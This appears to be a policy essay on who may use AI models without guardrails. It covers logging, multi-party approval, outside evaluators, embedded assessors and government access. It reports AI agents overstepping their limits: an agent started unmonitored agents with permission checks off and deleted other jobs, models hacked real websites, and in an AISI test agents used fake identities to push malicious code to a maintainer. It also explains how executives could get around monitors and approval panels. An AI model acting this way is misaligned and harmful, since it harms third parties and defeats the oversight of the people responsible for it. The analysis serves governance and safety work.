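In the third incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task. The task involved starting more agents on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. According to thezvi, old instructions caused the agent to start the others with their permission checks switched off and no monitoring. The agent then deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. The deletions drew attention, and the work ended soon afterwards.

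This incident comes closest to what Forethought fears. One insider had a team of AI agents working on sensitive machines, and nobody was watching. Staff found out because an agent interfered with other people's jobs, which a plotter would take care to avoid.

The incident was far from a coup. There is no sign that the employee meant any harm or that the agents were helpful-only, and the new agents went unmonitored because of leftover instructions. Anthropic's statement that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of such clusters is more worrying than the incident itself, though the company said it was working on this. The gap is minor if those employees are a few engineers on unusual projects, but if they include senior executives, the monitoring misses the people it would most need to cover.

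thezvi gives another reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a problem quickly. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began because of events at OpenAI.

Anthropic also chose which failures to publish, so these three cases can't show how often the controls fail. The company had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the risk report. According to The Next Web, the model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which it described as among the most informative about how well-aligned the company's systems are.

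### Anthropic against four tests

The table rates Anthropic's controls on helpful-only and reduced-safeguard models as of October 2026. "Undisclosed" means that neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor its safety roadmap contains a rule for that control. The ratings do not cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta.

| Test | Anthropic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No solo use | Undisclosed | Neither document bars a person from using a helpful-only model alone |
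| Logging | Partly met | Anthropic logs and monitors much internal use, but it misses some employees and knows of simple ways to disable the monitors |
| Multi-party authorisation | Undisclosed | Several people reviewed Model 2 before staff could use it, but neither document requires a second person to approve an individual's use |
| Coverage of top executives | Unmet | Anthropic recommends limits that would cover the chief executive, but its commitments to act on such recommendations depend on competitors, for example on whether it has a clear lead or can be confident that other developers are following them too |

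## Whether the restriction can be enforced, and who could hold access

It is easy to stop a junior engineer from using a helpful-only model alone, but much harder to stop a chief executive. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, explains that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review of what they did. Forethought suggests three ways to control these models, each of which an executive could evade in a different way.

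### Logged interfaces

A company can limit access to a helpful-only model to an interface that records every request, and have people other than the user read the records. This barely slows users down, since they don't wait for anyone's permission. The company pays for the reviewers' time and takes on some legal risk, because a court could demand the records as evidence.

Logging works best against slow misuse. Some preparations for a coup look like ordinary lobbying, and a reviewer might recognise them only after many sessions. Forethought therefore recommends telling reviewers what each user's job is. But reviewing logs afterwards does little good if a single answer can cause a disaster.

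A chief executive could order an engineer to switch off the logging, or choose friendly reviewers. Tamper-proof storage stops the executive from erasing old entries but not from blocking new ones. Continuously copying the logs to someone outside the company would be safer, because that person would notice if the entries stopped. Forethought recommends sharing logs with several trusted parties, and setting up AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

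### Multi-party authorisation

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests borrowing from the dual-control systems that guard nuclear weapons for multi-party authorisation, and using permissions that expire.

Much depends on who the approvers are. Suppose an executive wants a helpful-only model for a bad purpose, and each of three approvers would wrongly consent with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the probability that all three consent is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

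Now suppose the executive appoints all three approvers, and they think alike. Whatever persuades one persuades the others, so the probability that all three approve rises to 0.1. If the executive picked them for loyalty, it could be 0.5 or more, and adding more loyal approvers would hardly lower it. One approver whom the executive can't appoint, dismiss or promote is a better safeguard than several who owe the executive their jobs. Even if the other two always say yes, that one person keeps the probability at 0.1.

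The executive can also improve the odds by asking repeatedly. If each request to a new panel has a 0.1% chance of approval, 100 separate requests have about a 9.5% chance of at least one approval. A company should therefore record refusals and show them to the next panel.

Requiring several approvals mostly burdens honest researchers. If each approver independently rejects 5% of legitimate requests by mistake, a panel of three that must agree unanimously blocks about 14% of them, and the researchers whose requests are approved still have to wait. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power, since they are more likely to produce a powerful model without guardrails.

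Unlike a log, this design can prevent harm, but it offers no protection against complicit approvers. A chief executive could also replace or abolish the panel, unless the software requires the consent of someone outside the company to run.

### No standing model

A company could also keep no helpful-only model, and instead fine-tune one for each evaluation and delete it afterwards.

Deleting a helpful-only model and training a new version later takes staff time and computing power, and makes results harder to check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that independent evaluators need lasting access to the same model to repeat a test. They can't repeat it once the company deletes that model. The company also has to check each new version for the odd behaviour that crude helpful-only training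 can cause.

The benefit is that there is usually no model without guardrails for someone to steal or for a curious executive to try. This matters if, as Forethought believes, some leaders would consider a coup only once they saw an easy opportunity.

Deleting the unguarded model is a much weaker safeguard against an executive who already plans to misuse it. Staff who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove its refusals and so make another unguarded one. A chief executive could also order an unnecessary evaluation or tell staff to skip the deletion. Stix and colleagues want security strong enough that no employee can run a large fine-tuning job without monitoring. Once AI systems do the research, an executive may not need a willing engineer. Forethought suggests training those systems to refuse research that could serve good or bad ends until several people have approved it.

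A company could combine all three designs by requiring outside approval to create a helpful-only model, logging its use, and having a third party confirm its deletion. An executive would then have to get past three different people, but the arrangement fails if the executive appoints all three.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It is also building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls address carelessness rather than deliberate misuse, such as by an executive planning a coup.

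### Boards, regulators and the law

Stix and colleagues propose that an independent board, rather than the chief executive, decide whether a company's staff may use each advanced model. A team inside the company would test the model before the board decided. The board would also write a policy setting out who may use the model and for what. The board could include outside experts or government officials, audit permissions and request reviews.

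The report acknowledges that a board's power depends on how well it is protected from being overruled or disbanded, and cites OpenAI's previous board as an example. A board whose members the company appoints does not prevent the company's leaders from removing the rules that bind them.

Stix and colleagues also want companies to narrow permissions as models become more capable, granting access on a need-to-know basis. This is sensible protection against theft and misuse by junior staff, but it also moves a company towards giving a few people exclusive access to its most dangerous models. To address this, they propose sharing information with selected government agencies, so that officials know what the model can do and who may use it. Officials could then raise the alarm, but they would have no comparable model of their own.

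*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that companies tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use model versions with reduced safeguards, including helpful-only ones. The reports would also cover whether the company logs all use and which sensitive operations need several people's approval. Because these details could help a malicious insider, companies would submit them in a confidential annex.

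The number of people with access to a helpful-only model may be the most useful evidence for detecting a plot. If it fell from 200 to three, a regulator could ask who the three were. The proposed evidence about motive is less helpful because it relies on background checks and on colleagues reporting suspicious behaviour, and few companies are set up to apply either to their own chief executive.

The law already requires some of this reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models. They must also report on those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. However, as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company has to write one and follow it, but could probably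 comply with a plan that lets the chief executive use a helpful-only model alone.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to protect against insider threats and to describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. The code binds only the companies that sign it, and the underlying AI Act does not explicitly say whether it covers internal use.

### Access by capability

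Forethought's advice on who should hold powerful AI depends on what the AI can do:

| Capability | Who should have it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few holders, with no private company working unsupervised | Both the executive and the legislature oversee the work |
| Cyber attack and defence | People securing critical systems first, and others later | Several parties monitor use, and the first users exclude AI company executives |
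| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and government safety institutes | No team or group of executives has much better models or far more computing power |
| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many independent parties | Trusted outsiders get the same access as company executives and the head of state |

The exclusion of executives in the second row appears in a footnote. Forethought reasons that executives, like the staff who carry out post-training, are well placed to insert secret loyalties, so it would rather not also give them early use of a strong hacking tool.

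But one general-purpose model can have all four capabilities, so a company that publishes a helpful-only model to give everyone its strategic advice also gives everyone its help with hacking. Blocking classifiers let a company follow Forethought's advice more closely, because it can switch off the cyber classifier for a security team and leave the biology classifier on. Reduced-safeguard access therefore suits most purposes better than a helpful-only model. The main exception is evaluation, where the tester needs to know what a model can do without any refusals.

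### Outside evaluators

Evaluators outside the company also need models that do not refuse. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to carry out a cyberattack. They suggest protections such as giving evaluators access through an interface instead of a copy of the weights, using accounts that expire automatically, and recording what each evaluator does.

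A different danger is that agents act without permission, as happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. It gave them internet access and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it is allowed to do as a trusted partner. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

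In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. Out-Law News reports that AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day.

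No one at AISI was trying to misuse the models, so the incident provides little evidence about whether evaluators can be trusted with them. But it shows that a well-intentioned organization may not be ready to supervise the models it has access to. AISI was relying on general security monitoring, which flagged the incident only after it had happened, and conceded that it had been too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access. AISI (2026) reported in October that it had since done extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring.

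At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, in an environment that the evaluator has first tried to break out of. Prompts must state what is off limits, and a monitor must end any run that breaks those limits. These are reasonable precautions against a misbehaving model, but they would do less to stop a dishonest evaluator, who would choose the tasks and run the monitor.

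Anthropic can check such an evaluator by monitoring its traffic and cutting off access, but this gives the company power over the people meant to evaluate it. AISI at least answers to a government, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. A small private evaluator may have no comparable oversight.

### Embedded assessors

An assessor who works inside a company could check its chief executive without having sole use of any model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Those assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information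 and ask for delays.

People in this position could read the logs of helpful-only models, or serve as the approver whom the chief executive doesn't appoint. They would need the authority to block a request or report one to a regulator, because the right to publish a report months later would not stop a coup. They would also need protection from the company, since it grants their access. A regulator could protect them by requiring the company to have assessors and to get the regulator's approval before removing one.

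### Vetted users and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, because its ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws would help attackers.

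This is close to Forethought's advice to let defenders use cyber capabilities first, but it is also a form of exclusive access. Only Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks, and then a private company decided who else could use it. Forethought thinks hacking military robots and AI systems could be one route to a coup, so a lead in hacking could matter even without political skill.

Giving access to several partners is much better than giving it to one holder, and Anthropic's later Fable models gave the public much of the same general ability, with guardrails. The arrangement becomes harder to defend the longer the partners' lead lasts and the fewer organisations share it.

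Each partner also needs checking, because someone who finds a serious flaw could keep it secret and exploit it later. Forethought suggests having several people oversee the work, so that no one person is alone in knowing of an important flaw, or having AI monitor the defenders until they have fixed it. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing its rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. Partners cannot monitor Anthropic's own use of the model the way Anthropic can monitor theirs.

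### Governments

A government is the obvious body to check a chief executive because it can investigate and punish companies. But a government also controls an army, and Forethought considers heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Giving a government the best models without guardrails could therefore remove the danger from a chief executive but create a larger one from a head of state.

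In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to let the government access top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Early access need not include a helpful-only version, but a government that can force a company to withdraw a model is in a strong position to ask for one.

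Forethought proposes sharing such access between the executive and the legislature, and including members of every major party. If only the president's officials had access, an arrangement meant to check the company would concentrate power in the executive. Secrecy makes this worse, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

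Companies can check a government by refusing some uses of their models. Anthropic and the Pentagon have already clashed over such limits. Forethought recommends contracts that give both sides real bargaining power, including the power to veto especially dangerous projects. A supplier's refusal could slow a president who wanted AI systems loyal to one person, but it would have little effect if a rival company agreed to supply them. It would also let an unelected chief executive decide what an elected government may do. Legislators and courts are better placed to set those limits, provided they have technical staff who can tell whether the executive branch and its suppliers comply.
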